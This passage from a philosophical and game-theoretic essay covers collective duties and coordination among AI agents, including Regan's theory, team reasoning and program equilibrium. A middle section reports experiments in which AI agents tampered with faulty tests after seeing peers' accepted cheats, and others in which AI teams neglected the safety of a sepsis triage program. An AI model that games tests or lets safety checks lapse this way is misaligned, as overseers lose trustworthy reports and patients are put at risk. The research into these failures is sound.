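| Second pass, step 5 | B made an error at step 5 last time | Drops B and goes back |
| Third pass, steps 2 to 4 | B is outside the group and will wait, so A does best to wait | Goes on |
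| Third pass, steps 5 to 7 | There are no candidates left to check | Waits |

B passes the formal test at step 1 because it acts consistently on its false belief. A catches the error a round later, and the result is worth 6 instead of 0. The records still leak, but A has done the best it could with a faulty partner.

Regan proves in an appendix that this works for any number of agents, assuming there is always a single best plan. Those who follow P without error never drop one another, so they always consider the same group and plan. Every return from step 5 removes at least one agent, so that loop must end. Eventually all who remain stop together and act on the same plan.

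P does not determine when A and B stop, though. If they reach step 6 with no errors, they may both stop or both repeat the loop, and either is correct as long as they do the same. Regan's proof that they eventually stop relies on no agent being able to go through infinitely many steps. That is enough for his purposes, but two programs with a leak to fix by 14:05 could keep looping together past the deadline. An engineer would want to add an instruction to stop at the first opportunity.

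### Why P concerns how agents decide

An agent following P checks how a fellow co-operator reasons and whether that co-operator will act on its own conclusion. The agent never has to find out directly whether the co-operator will isolate. If A first had to know B's final act, A's method would revert to act-utilitarianism.

Regan shows that it is not enough for agents to perform the act that P would recommend without following the procedure. For example, both agents might wait out of pure self-interest. If A had applied P, it would have found B uncooperative and waited, so A has done what P would have recommended. The same is true of B, yet the leak continues. Regan proves more generally that no theory that assesses only acts can be adaptable.

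So an auditor would need evidence of how A decided, not just a log showing that A waited, to judge whether A satisfied the theory. A needs the same kind of evidence about B, which is why programs that can read each other's code are an attractive way to apply the idea.

Regan admits that following a required decision procedure takes time and effort, and that in some cases it could do more harm than the decision is worth. His example is a mad telepath who will bomb a department store if he detects anyone using the procedure. For a network agent, a more ordinary harm is delay, since records leak while it checks its partner. Regan replies that every theory faces this problem or a different one, because a theory that assesses only acts isn't adaptable, and any further requirement could itself have bad effects.

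### How an agent could know

P requires an agent to "ascertain" many things about the others, by which Regan means only that the agent forms a correct belief, whether from experience, observation or a lucky guess. He offers P as a definition of the right act, not as a practical method. In practice, he recommends something close to the first, five-step procedure, with the assumption that the others make no mistakes and stop at the first opportunity. That is sensible for people, but it brings back the error that the first procedure missed. He adds that in large groups an agent can estimate how many others of each kind are willing without identifying them one by one.

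A sometimes cannot have a correct belief about whether B is willing. B might be so perverse that it becomes willing whenever A believes it unwilling, and unwilling whenever A believes it willing. Whatever A believes is then false, so A cannot satisfy the theory. Regan considers excluding such agents from the start but is not sure that this is fair to them.

Pinkert thinks the problem is much more common than that. On his account, an agent has to find the other co-operators by approaching them with proposals and asking whether they would take part, because it can't find them purely by thinking. If Ann and Ben, his two factory owners, choose at the same moment, Regan's theory tacitly assumes that they had an earlier chance to talk. If they had no such chance, the theory requires something they can't do, and a weaker version without that requirement loses its guarantee, since both owners could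 satisfy it and still pollute. If they did have the chance, Pinkert's own requirement gives the same result and is simpler.

Regan can answer part of this, because an agent can learn about a partner without asking. Agent A may know from a shared register that B runs the same software with the same instructions, and need no message. But A must get this evidence from somewhere, and P does not provide it. If A knows nothing about B, the guarantee applies only if A happens to guess right.

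### Starting from "what should we do?"

Other accounts leave out the mutual checking and change the question each agent starts with. The first network game is a Hi-lo game, which has two equilibria, one of them better for everyone. An agent that asks "what should I do?" gets only the conditional advice of act-utilitarianism. The game theorist Michael Bacharach argued that people facing such games often ask "what should we do?", pick the best combination of acts, and then do their own part in it. This is called team reasoning, and in the network game it leads directly to isolating.

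Agents might also come to co-operate by weighing probabilities, as A does when it gives B even odds. Schwenkenbecher replies that team reasoning explains co-operation even in a prisoner's dilemma, where each agent does better by not contributing, whatever the odds that the other contributes. This difference also makes a team reasoner vulnerable. In the second network game, where each firm has its own accounts, a team reasoner isolates and gets 0 if its partner reasons only for itself.

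For this reason Natalie Gold and Robert Sugden, who developed Bacharach's ideas, include a condition of assurance. In their standard version, a member should do its part when the members have common knowledge that they all identify with the group and want its goal achieved, and that one plan is best for that goal. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

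Bacharach also considered groups in which each member reasons as part of the team only with some probability, w. Suppose that a network agent that doesn't reason this way always waits. A team plan to isolate then yields 10 if both agents take part, 0 if one does and 6 if neither does, while a plan to wait yields 6 for certain. Isolating is the better plan when

10w² + 6(1 − w)² > 6, that is, 16w² > 12w, or w > 0.75.

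This is twice the threshold of 0.375 that applied when A considered only its own act. It is higher because the team has to allow for either member failing, and compares isolating with a plan under which both reliably wait. An agent with w at 0.5 would isolate if it treated B's act as an independent gamble, but would wait if it were choosing a plan for both. So an instruction to "think as a team" can make an agent more cautious.

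### We-reasoning about duties

Schwenkenbecher applies the idea to morality under the name "we-reasoning". An agent who reasons this way also considers options that only several agents together can carry out, then works out its own part in the best of them. On her account, agents have an obligation together when each has sufficient reason to rank such an option highest.

She illustrates this with a man in Perth who was trapped between a train and the platform until dozens of commuters freed him by pushing the train. A commuter who thought only about her own effect could reasonably have concluded that one more push would almost certainly make no difference. If everyone had reasoned that way, nobody would have pushed. A commuter who starts from "enough of us could tilt the train" has a reason to push and to call others over. This commuter treats the others' willingness as something she can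 still change, whereas Regan's agents treat it as a fact to discover.

The two accounts also differ over knowledge: Regan requires true beliefs, while Schwenkenbecher bases obligations on the evidence a conscientious agent would have. Her account includes a duty to look for evidence and often to provide it. Her standard is easier to build into software, but she gives no rule for when to stop we-reasoning and considers a general one impossible. Sometimes an agent should we-reason unless it has reason to think the others will defect, and sometimes only if it has reason to think they will co-operate. A designer would have to choose between these conditions for each task, and choosing the second for both network agents could bring back the deadlock.

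An agent also has to notice that a joint option exists. Schwenkenbecher, in *Getting Our Act Together*, warns that uncertainty about others may keep people from seeing a situation as calling for co-operation. Blomberg and Petersson hold that agents can have an obligation together only if they have the capacity to see the situation from the group's perspective. A planner that lists only "isolate my half" and "keep my half open" as its options would lack that capacity, however well it predicted its partner.

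### Public plans and duties to respond

Agents that can communicate need not each work out the plan alone. In *Collective obligations, group plans and individual actions*, Tamminga and Duijf study groups that design a plan and then publicly adopt it, and they set out when such a plan successfully co-ordinates the members. The plan must ensure that the individual acts combine into a group act that fulfils the obligation. In the network case, the plan "both halves should end up in the same state" would not be enough, because A could follow it by isolating and B by waiting, each expecting the other to match. The plan "A and B both isolate at 14:05" rules out that mismatch.

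When members adopt a plan publicly, each learns what the others have committed to do, which also changes the situation in which it decides. They still need to trust one another, since, as Regan points out, each party to an agreement often keeps it only because it expects the other to do so.

An agent's obligations as a member of a group may differ from its obligations as an individual. Tamminga and Hindriks argue that when a collective must bring something about, there may be no individual who is obliged to do so, but every member is obliged to help ensure that the collective does.

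Collins (2019), in *Group Duties*, denies that unorganised groups have duties. Collins interprets the claim that such a group ought to act as meaning that each member has a "coordination duty", a duty to act in response to the others with a view to the outcome. Members of a coalition, who share a goal and are disposed to work with one another towards it, should use a form of we-reasoning, while members of a mere combination, such as strangers at an accident, should each reason as an individual. Collins accepts that coordination duties are less likely to produce good results in a combination.

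Two agents form a coalition if both aim to stop the leak and are disposed to help each other. If each serves only its own firm's accounts, they are a combination, and a designer who tells one of them to reason as a team does not make the other a teammate.

### A case that divides the two views

Schwenkenbecher imagines two people in separate rooms who cannot communicate. Each has a red button, and a person pinned under a log somewhere else will be freed only if both press their buttons. Neither knows what the other will do. She expects most people to agree that both ought to press. The readiness view can also support this conclusion. Pressing the button alone has no downside, so on Aas's flexible standard of certainty even a small chance of success would be enough.

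The views have different implications if pressing alone makes the log slip and injures the victim further. Suppose freeing the victim is worth 10, leaving things as they are 0, and the extra injury −15. If p is the chance that the other person presses, pressing is worthwhile when 10p > 15(1 − p), or p > 0.6. With no information, each person puts p at 0.5, so pressing has an expected value of −2.5.

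Under the readiness view, both people may leave their buttons alone, provided that each would press if sure enough of the other. Regan's theory requires pressing if the person in the other room is in fact willing and carries out P without a mistake. Someone applying P correctly would identify that person as a co-operator, and the best plan for the two of them is to press. If the other person were unwilling, the theory would require not pressing, even though the evidence would be the same.

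If neither agent presses, both may have followed the readiness rule, but at least one has not satisfied P. Under Regan's theory that is a failure, even if it was only a wrong guess that nobody could have avoided. A designer can build an agent that follows the readiness rule even when cut off from its partner, but cannot guarantee that the agent will then satisfy P, because that depends on facts about the partner that the agent cannot learn.

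## The view that some duties should not depend on what others do

Under both Regan's theory and the readiness view, an agent that knows nobody else will contribute need not contribute either. Many people don't think about their own conduct this way. They vote for candidates who cannot win, and they turn down work they find immoral even though someone else will do it. Some philosophers think they are right to do so. Experiments from 2026 also suggest that following one another's example can make AI agents behave worse.

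### George and the other chemists

Woodard (2003), in *Group-Based Reasons for Action*, discusses a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams. George is a newly qualified chemist with a young family, and his only job offer is to help develop chemical weapons. If he refuses, another chemist will take the job and do it just as well, so refusing would cost his family an income without slowing the research. Woodard thinks he should refuse anyway, because the best thing the chemists could do together is turn down all such work, and refusing is George's part in that. Woodard calls this a "group-based reason", a reason to do something because it belongs to a good pattern of action that the members of a group could carry out.

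Regan accepts such reasons only when enough of the others are willing to cooperate. Woodard thinks that the others' unwillingness usually weakens the reason but does not remove it. Someone deciding whether to diet still counts dieting as an option even if they predict that they will give up, and he thinks we should list a group's options in the same way, by asking what it could do. He admits that my prediction about my own diet depends partly on what I now decide, while my prediction about another chemist does not, but he replies that neither prediction affects which options to list. He seems right about the list, but that doesn't settle which options give George a reason to act. Parfit treats the other agent's choice as part of the circumstances when one agent asks what it should do, so he could accept the same list and deny that George has any such reason.

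Woodard (2017), in *Three Conceptions of Group-Based Reasons*, tries to isolate the intuition with a case where acting alone has no drawback and no benefit. Paddy and Compo can each cut their carbon emissions by 100 grams, but the environment benefits only if they cut 200 grams between them. Whenever Paddy cuts 100 grams, Compo emits 100 grams more. If Paddy still has more reason to cut than not to, the reason must come from the pattern in which both cut. For readers who feel no such reason, Woodard offers a harsher case. You are about to buy a lampshade when you learn that it is made from human skin, and another buyer is waiting to take it. Nearly everyone would see a reason to refuse. But Woodard concedes that this reason may come from some other moral rule against buying such things, in which case the pattern of universal refusal does not explain it. The same doubt applies to George, who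 may simply have a reason not to make weapons.

An agent that always did its part in the best pattern would be dangerous. Even if everyone would be better off driving on the other side of the road, a driver who switched alone could kill people. Woodard answers that group-based reasons compete with ordinary reasons about the consequences of the single act, and that the driver's ordinary reasons win. A designer could imitate this in the first network game by adding a fixed bonus, g, to the value of isolating. If p is again A's probability that B will isolate, A isolates when

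10p + g > 6(1 − p), or p > (6 − g)/16.

With no bonus, the threshold is 0.375. A bonus of 2 lowers it to 0.25, so two agents that each put p at 0.3 now both isolate and stop the leak instead of both waiting. But if 0.3 is an accurate forecast, the bonus leads each agent to choose the option with the lower expected value, since isolating is worth 3 before the bonus is added and waiting is worth 4.2. If the bonus, g, is above 6, A isolates even when it is certain that B will not. Woodard gives no rule for how large the bonus should be.

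### An obligation to do one's part anyway

*From Global Collective Obligations to Institutional Obligations* (Wringe 2014) argues that if a group ought, all things considered, to do something, then each member has a pro tanto obligation to do their part in any set of actions that would achieve it. Such an obligation always counts in favour of acting, but other considerations can outweigh it. The argument draws on Kant, who asks each of us to act as if we were making laws for a community in which everyone treats everyone else as an end. Wringe takes this to be a community in which every obligation is met, including those of groups. Anyone who wants that must also want the necessary means, and a group can act only through its members, so the moral law requires the members to act.

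The obligation is only pro tanto, meaning that other considerations can outweigh it, so members can have several obligations that conflict. If any twelve of twenty network agents could stop a leak, all twenty would have an obligation to help, but those with more important things to do could be excused.

Aas objects that such obligations can be pointless. In his example of a towing company, the driver relies on the owner to provide somewhere to leave the cars. If the owner has not done so, Aas sees no reason to say that the driver has even a pro tanto obligation to hitch up a car. The Kantian argument is weakest here, because the lawmaker wants all the members to act so that together they fulfil the obligation, and one member's act without the others is not a means to fulfilling it. Woodard counts even Wringe among the philosophers who require the others to cooperate, because of a later article.

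Another of Wringe's principles is easier to defend. When a group has a stringent obligation that it is unlikely to meet without coordination, each member must promote ways of organising, as far as they can. Aas's conditional version of this duty would allow all the German officers to stay silent, whereas Wringe's principle requires an officer who can signal safely to do so without waiting for the others. Wringe applies the principle only where failure would violate many people's basic rights, which an ordinary data leak might not do. But sending a status message takes so little effort that a designer can require agents to do it anyway.

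### Refusals and contributions

George's refusal would hurt him and his family. If Ann, the factory owner in Pinkert's example, cleaned up alone, she would ruin her workers without saving any fish. Pinkert argues that theories based on what everyone could do together face a dilemma here. A theory that requires Ann to clean up alone is reckless. A theory that makes an exception for such cases, or weighs her individual effect against the joint one as Woodard's does, allows both owners to pollute, and then nobody has done anything wrong although 100 fishers have needlessly lost their living. Woodard could say that each owner still had some reason to produce cleanly, but neither is at fault for acting on a stronger reason. Pinkert's requirement does better here, because under it an owner who would not have followed the other's lead is at fault.

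The most persuasive examples of unconditional duties are refusals, such as George's and the lampshade buyer's. The best counterexamples are burdensome contributions that are useless alone, such as hitching up a car with nowhere to take it. A designer can treat refusals and contributions of this kind differently. Suppose agents A and B are both ordered never to delete the incident log. If B deletes its copy, A has at least as much reason to keep its own, which may now be the only evidence of what happened. But if each agent must isolate half of a network and B leaves its half open, A achieves nothing by isolating the other half.

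A rough test is whether the act would still serve its purpose if nobody else did the same. George's refusal fails this test if its purpose is to reduce the supply of chemical weapons, but passes if its purpose is to keep George from making them. So a rule such as "do not help build weapons" needs to state its purpose. An AI agent that thought the purpose was to reduce the total supply could accept almost any harmful job by reasoning that another agent would otherwise do it. That would often be true, as it is for Pinkert's arms dealer.

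### Taking up the slack

Other people's failures can also increase what someone owes. In *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping*, Finley (2023) imagines six drowning children and three swimmers, each of whom can save two children easily and three at most. One swimmer saves two and then sees that the others will do nothing. Peter Singer's view implies that this swimmer must go back for a third child. Liam Murphy thinks that nobody has to do more than they would have to if everyone did their share, because requiring more would be unfair.

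Finley assumes that the willing must take up at least some slack, and argues that the unfairness comes from the shirkers, not the principle. Smith and Jones wrong both the children they could have saved and the swimmer who has to do extra work. Jones might reply that, with Smith unwilling, his help would have made no difference to the first swimmer, who would still have had to save three. Finley answers that each failure helps produce the extra burden, just as each vote for a winning candidate helps elect them even if no single vote was decisive.

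The duty to take up the slack left by others depends on what they do, but in the opposite direction from the readiness rule, since the willing agent owes more as others do less. It makes sense only where one agent can do another's part. Agent A cannot isolate B's half of the network, so the duty does not apply to A. Where any twelve of twenty agents are enough, a spare agent could replace one that refused.

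The philosopher L. J. Cohen worried that people would be tempted to shirk if they knew that others would cover for them. Finley replies that shirkers remain in the wrong, but this does not answer the worry if it is only psychological. For AI agents the incentive matters a great deal, because a firm that knows its partner's agent will step in has less reason to pay for a reliable agent of its own. A designer who adopts slack-taking should at least record who left the slack, so that they can be charged for it.

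### Detaching conduct from that of others

Some contributions, such as cutting one's own emissions, do a little good but cannot solve the problem alone. Jamieson (2007), in *When Utilitarians Should Be Virtue Theorists*, argues that even someone who cares only about results should usually make such contributions without checking what others are doing. People who keep track of others' conduct on climate change tend to become cynical and do nothing, which discourages others who check. Jamieson thinks the best results come from "generally uncoupling my behavior from that of others", where "generally" leaves room for exceptions. He proposes doing this by developing virtues, meaning traits that produce good behaviour without a fresh calculation each time.

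Wündisch (2013) replies in *Green Votes not Green Virtues* that virtues of this kind are implausible, would take too long to instil and are too inflexible. The objection about time has less force for software, since a firm can give all its agents a new instruction in an afternoon. Inflexibility remains a problem, because an agent that ignores its partner's conduct will isolate its half of the network in every incident, even if its partner never isolates the other half. It is also an empirical question whether an AI agent with an unconditional rule will keep to it when it sees others break it.

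### Agents that saw others cheat

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions, which made no exception for what teammates did, prohibited tampering with the tests or writing code aimed at particular test inputs, and required an agent that could not complete the task to write "ABORT" and explain why.

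Only 7 percent of agents that worked alone cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94 percent of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that the checking software had labelled "accepted", compared with 4 percent of those that had seen only honest work. The team instructions also contributed to the difference from solo agents, because they said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When Vaid gave solo agents that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. Another experiment better isolated the effect of peers by varying the number of accepted cheats in the record.

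| Share of agents that cheated | No accepted cheat in the record | One accepted cheat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that the ranking of models may depend on the setting, since other researchers found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

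Catching cheats gave only partial protection against further cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one in the record cheated too. Cheating also spread without labels. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. Warnings from honest agents worked much better before the system had accepted a cheat. After the same warning, 20 percent of agents cheated when the cheat in the record had no label, and 82 percent when it was labelled "accepted".

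None of these agents was told to follow the rule only if others did, so the experiments can't show how well such an instruction would work. They do show that an agent with an unconditional instruction may still let its compliance depend on what others do, though it is less clear why. Agents may have read the label as permission, which would explain why changing only the label changed how many cheated. They may also have learned from the record how to pass an otherwise impossible test, which would explain why so many copied cheats that had been rejected. If the second explanation is right, the spread of cheating has less to do with how agents regard rules, and hiding the cheating code might help more than rewording the prohibition.

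### When nobody in particular is responsible

Peers can also weaken an agent's sense of duty even when they don't set a bad example. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of one manager and eight coders, all running the same model. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up.

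Programs built by teams usually caught fewer cases than those built by single agents. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, 36 for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. Teams were less likely to test the whole program, to discover that it was missing patients, and to try to fix it when they did. Single agents outscored teams by 24 points on average across the models, but the gap fell to 4 points once Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for those three behaviours. This is good evidence of diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group does less because the others are there. The same behaviours explained the gap less well on a second task, building a news recommender.

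Srinivasan and colleagues tried telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system and should fix any problem it saw, whichever part the problem came from. This is about as unconditional as an instruction can be, but it did not reliably close the gap on the sepsis task. Making one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file, raised the share of cases caught by an average of 26 points over the ordinary team. Adding a written safety specification raised the gain to 32 points. So whether a duty is conditional seems to matter less than whether one identifiable agent holds it. But these agents all worked for the same employer, which could appoint a lead, and all were Claude models.

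Agents with different employers are closer to the network case. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams in which each user had a separate agent with a single coordinator that served everyone, in 77 scenarios across four settings. In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message one another achieved 30 percent of the best possible result, compared with 64 percent for the coordinator. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 percent for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 82 to 25 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, although the larger teams also faced different scenarios.

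The coordinator could see every user's request, so its advantage may come from information as well as from undivided responsibility. Paliskara and colleagues ran a better test of responsibility when they added a lead and left each user with their own agent. Teams of Claude agents with a lead did better than teams without one at every size.

Fixed instructions also worked well in a simulated clinic with a full calendar. The strongest set required every agent to book urgent patients for the same day without offering alternatives, to act on information from other callers, and to book before ending the call. With these instructions, Opus 5 got the urgent patient a timely appointment and the displaced patient a new one in 95.3 percent of cases, up from 70.5 percent. The figure for the coordinator was 84.3 percent.

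Ignoring other agents was a mistake when personal assistants placed group orders in a study by Paliskara and colleagues. One user's request, such as wanting only a side dish, had nearly always been sent to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had often not received it by checkout. Letting only a lead agent check out hardly helped. For Opus 5, 47 percent of previously failed runs then met the request, compared with 46 percent when the researchers simply reran them. Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages raised this to 73 percent, so requiring the agent to hear from the others first helped more than assigning a lead. None of the agents had a specified rule about when to contribute, and their users wanted partly incompatible things, so the results are weak evidence of how a conditional rule would work among agents with an agreed joint task.

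### One specification with several kinds of duty

A specification for agent A in the network case could combine these duties:

> 1. Never alter or delete incident records, even if another agent has done so and the system accepted it.
> 2. Send B a status report every ten seconds, whether or not B replies.
> 3. You are the incident lead. At 14:02, send B a signed proposal that you both isolate at 14:05.
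> 4. If B's signed acceptance arrives before 14:04, isolate your half at 14:05. Otherwise, keep traffic flowing and alert the staff of both firms.

The first rule is a prohibition that applies whatever B does. It takes priority over the other rules, so A may not delete records even if B demands that as a condition of cooperating. Vaid's results suggest that the wording alone may not prevent violations. In one experiment, a note saying that the team record was purely informational reduced cheating by GPT-4.1 only from 86 to 80 percent. The firms would do better to make it impossible for either agent to delete records.

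The second rule requires a status report unconditionally, which is reasonable because a report takes almost no effort and is useful even if B stays silent. Isolating half the network is burdensome and is useless if only one agent does it, so only the fourth rule, which covers isolation, has a trigger.

The third rule assigns a role. An agent with a conditional disposition acts when something is true of the others, so two such agents can each wait for the other to meet the condition. If A's role is to make the proposal, A cannot comply by waiting for B to make one. Roles do not remove every condition, since Aas's driver has a clear role and still needs somewhere to take the car. Someone also has to assign the roles. An employer can do that for its own team, but two firms have to agree in advance which agent will lead and what happens if it goes down. They might instruct B to send a proposal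 if none arrives from A by 14:03.

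## Programs that condition on other programs

Agents that choose at the same moment cannot meet Pinkert's requirement, because neither can see the other's act in time to respond to it. But the firms installed their agents' programs before the leak began, so agents A and B can read each other's programs before either acts. Some game theorists and computer scientists have therefore made an agent's cooperation depend on the other agent's program instead of its act.

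### Responding to a program instead of an act

Promises that depend on each other's outcomes can fail to determine what happens. In *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, Kalai, Kalai and colleagues imagine two shops that each advertise a television at $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices fits both advertisements, since each price would have to be $50 below the other. If two players in a prisoner's dilemma each promise to match the other's choice, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both fit their promises. The "if and only if" rule also allowed two outcomes. Kalai and colleagues avoid these problems by letting a commitment depend only on the other side's commitment, not on the resulting action. For example, each advertisement could contain a posted price and a rule for responding to the competitor's posted price. Any two such advertisements determine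 exactly one pair of prices.

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) describes games in which each player submits a program that can read the text of the other players' programs. The programs' outputs are the players' actions. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of such a game, meaning a set of programs such that no player would gain by submitting a different one while the others keep theirs.

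That changes the incentives in the second network game, where each firm gets 3 if both agents isolate and 1 if both wait. If only one agent isolates, its firm gets 0 and the other firm gets 5. When the agents can't read each other's programs, a firm gains by switching its agent from isolating to waiting, because the other agent's act stays the same. But if the other agent can read the new program, it may respond by waiting as well.

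### Contributing only with an identical text

Tennenholtz's own program for the prisoner's dilemma comes to this:

```
if other_program == my_program:
    contribute
else:
    wait
```

If both firms submit this program, the texts match and both agents isolate. If one firm submits anything else, the other firm's agent waits, so the deviating firm gets at most 1 instead of 3. The two programs therefore form an equilibrium, even if the firms never deal with each other again.

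A's and B's programs can match even though each has to isolate a different half. Tennenholtz's general version tells each program which player it is acting for, so the firms can agree on one file that contains instructions for both roles.

This program's weakness is that it compares only text. Suppose B's firm renames a variable, adds a comment or makes a routine security update. Both programs then find a mismatch and wait. Each firm gets 1, although both wanted to cooperate and chose the same rule.

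Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, in their own *Program Equilibrium*, point out that many different texts can define the same program. They regard a general test for comparing what programs do as unrealistic, so they restrict the programs to simple decision trees whose conditions can refer to the other agent's behaviour. Mutual cooperation is then a possible outcome even when the texts differ. But deciding whether a group of these programs has any consistent outcome is still NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

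### Contributing only on proof

Another approach is to contribute only after proving that the other agent will. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study a program called DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation":

```
def DUPOC(other):
    for each text of at most k characters:
        if the text proves "other(DUPOC) = contribute":
            return contribute
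    return wait
```

The proofs are in a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers that can also express statements about programs. As long as the system proves only true statements, DUPOC never contributes alone. The two programs can differ in their text and even their programming language.

When two copies of DUPOC meet, both contribute if k is large enough. This is less obvious, because each looks for a proof that the other will contribute, which the other will do only if it finds such a proof itself. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen, some 95 percent guessed that the search would end without a proof and the program would wait.

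Let p be the statement "two copies of DUPOC both contribute". If p has a proof of at most k characters, each copy finds it and contributes, so p is true. The formal system can prove this implication from the code.

A proof of p follows from this by a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Löb's theorem states that if a system can prove "if p is provable, then p", it can prove p. We can set aside the limit on length for now. The argument uses a sentence S that refers to itself: "If S is provable, then p."

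1. Suppose that S is provable. The system can then prove "if S is provable, then p", because that is what S says. It can also prove that S is provable, by checking the proof. Together these give a proof of p.
2. So if S is provable, p is provable. The code ensures that if p is provable, p is true. It follows that if S is provable, then p.
3. The last sentence of step 2 is S itself, so the system has proved S.
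4. Since S is provable, p follows by step 2.

The limit matters because without it DUPOC could go on searching forever when no proof exists. Critch had earlier proved a version of the theorem for searches with a limit. Suppose the system can show, for every large enough k, that p would be true if p had a proof of at most f(k) characters. If f(k) grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of k, then p is provable for every k above some threshold. Logarithmic growth is enough because the proof has to include the number k, which takes about log k digits to write. DUPOC allows k characters, which is far more. But k must still be above the threshold, since a search limited to ten characters cannot even prove that a program that always waits will wait.

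Two copies of DUPOC also form a program equilibrium. DUPOC never contributes alone, so a firm that submits a different program can never get 5 and gets at most 3.

The same argument leads to a bad outcome for CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection"), which contributes unless it can prove that the other agent will wait. If there were a short enough proof that two copies of CUPOD both wait, both would find it and wait. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists for large k, so both copies do wait. Critch and colleagues suggest that institutions about to reveal their inner workings should first change from a CUPOD-like policy to a DUPOC-like one.

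A third program, CIMCIC, is closer to "I will if you will". It contributes if it can prove "if I contribute, the other contributes". If the proof system is sound, CIMCIC cannot meet this condition by proving that it will wait, even though the statement is automatically true in elementary logic whenever it waits. If it found such a proof within the limit, it would contribute, and the system would have proved something false. Critch and colleagues show that two copies contribute for large k, although the code does not specify who goes first.

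Intuition is a poor guide to these programs, so computer-checked proofs are valuable. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the theory in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Language-model agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines. The proofs confirm that two copies of DUPOC contribute. They also show that when DUPOC meets CUPOD, DUPOC waits and CUPOD contributes, which settles a question Critch and colleagues had left open.

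They also overturn an answer that Critch and colleagues had marked as easy. The question was what happens when a program that waits if it can prove "if I contribute, the other will wait" faces a partner that always contributes. Critch and colleagues thought both would contribute. But a proof that the program will wait also proves its condition for waiting, so Löb's theorem applies again and the program waits. A designer might well have installed this program, thinking it a harmless precaution.

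Searching for a proof by checking all texts in alphabetical order also takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues reply that the theorem doesn't depend on the order, so two copies of the same program could try the known proof first and finish in a fraction of a second. A different partner would still require a search. Many AI agents also run on neural networks, and Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) note in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* that another agent can't understand a network's millions of numerical parameters by reading them. Proving what such an agent will do may be impossible.

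### Running the other program

An agent that cannot analyse another program may still be able to run it. The obvious rule is to simulate the other agent and copy what it does. But if both agents follow this rule, A simulates B, which simulates A, and so on without end. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, stops the regress with a small probability, ε, of contributing without checking:

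```
with probability ε:
    contribute
otherwise:
    run other_program against this program
    do whatever it does
```

Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. In this comparison, each round corresponds to a simulation inside a single decision.

Suppose both firms submit this program. Each run in the chain of simulations has a chance ε of being the last, so the chance that the chain goes beyond n runs is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. The average length is 1/ε runs. If ε is 0.1, that is ten runs, and only about one chain in 200 goes beyond 50. The last program in the chain contributes, the program that simulated it copies this, and so on back to the start. Both agents therefore isolate their halves every time, even though each has only a one in ten chance of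 contributing without checking.

A smaller ε means a longer wait, which matters when records are leaking. But ε must not be too large either, or a firm could profit from the unchecked contributions. Suppose B's firm submits a program that always waits. A then isolates with probability ε, so B's firm expects

5ε + 1(1 − ε) = 1 + 4ε.

This is less than the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation if ε is below 1/2.

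A subtler program does better by waiting only some of the time. Let q be the probability that B's program contributes. A's simulation of B uses different random numbers from B's real run, so A cannot tell what B will do this time. A contributes with probability c = ε + (1 − ε)q, whatever B actually does, and B's firm expects

3qc + 5(1 − q)c + 1(1 − q)(1 − c).

Substituting for c and subtracting the result from 3 gives the amount that B's firm loses by deviating:

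(1 − q)[2 − 4ε − (1 − ε)q].

The deviation is unprofitable as long as the square bracket is not negative. The bracket shrinks as q rises, and approaches 1 − 3ε as q approaches 1. So no value of q makes the deviation profitable if ε is at most 1/3, but some value does if ε is larger. At ε = 0.4, for example, always waiting yields 2.6, while contributing five times out of six yields about 3.02. As long as the two agents' random numbers are independent, no more sophisticated program can beat this bound, because A's response depends only on how likely the other program is to contribute.

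The bound on ε depends on the payoffs. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) allows ε up to 2/3 in a game with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. In that game, waiting gains a player 1 whatever the other does, so waiting occasionally has no special advantage. In the network game, waiting gains 2 if the other agent contributes and 1 if the other agent also waits. A program that seldom waits therefore gains 2 nearly every time it does, because the other agent is nearly always contributing. With an ε of 2/3 in the network game, a partner that always waited would have an expected payoff of about 3.67.

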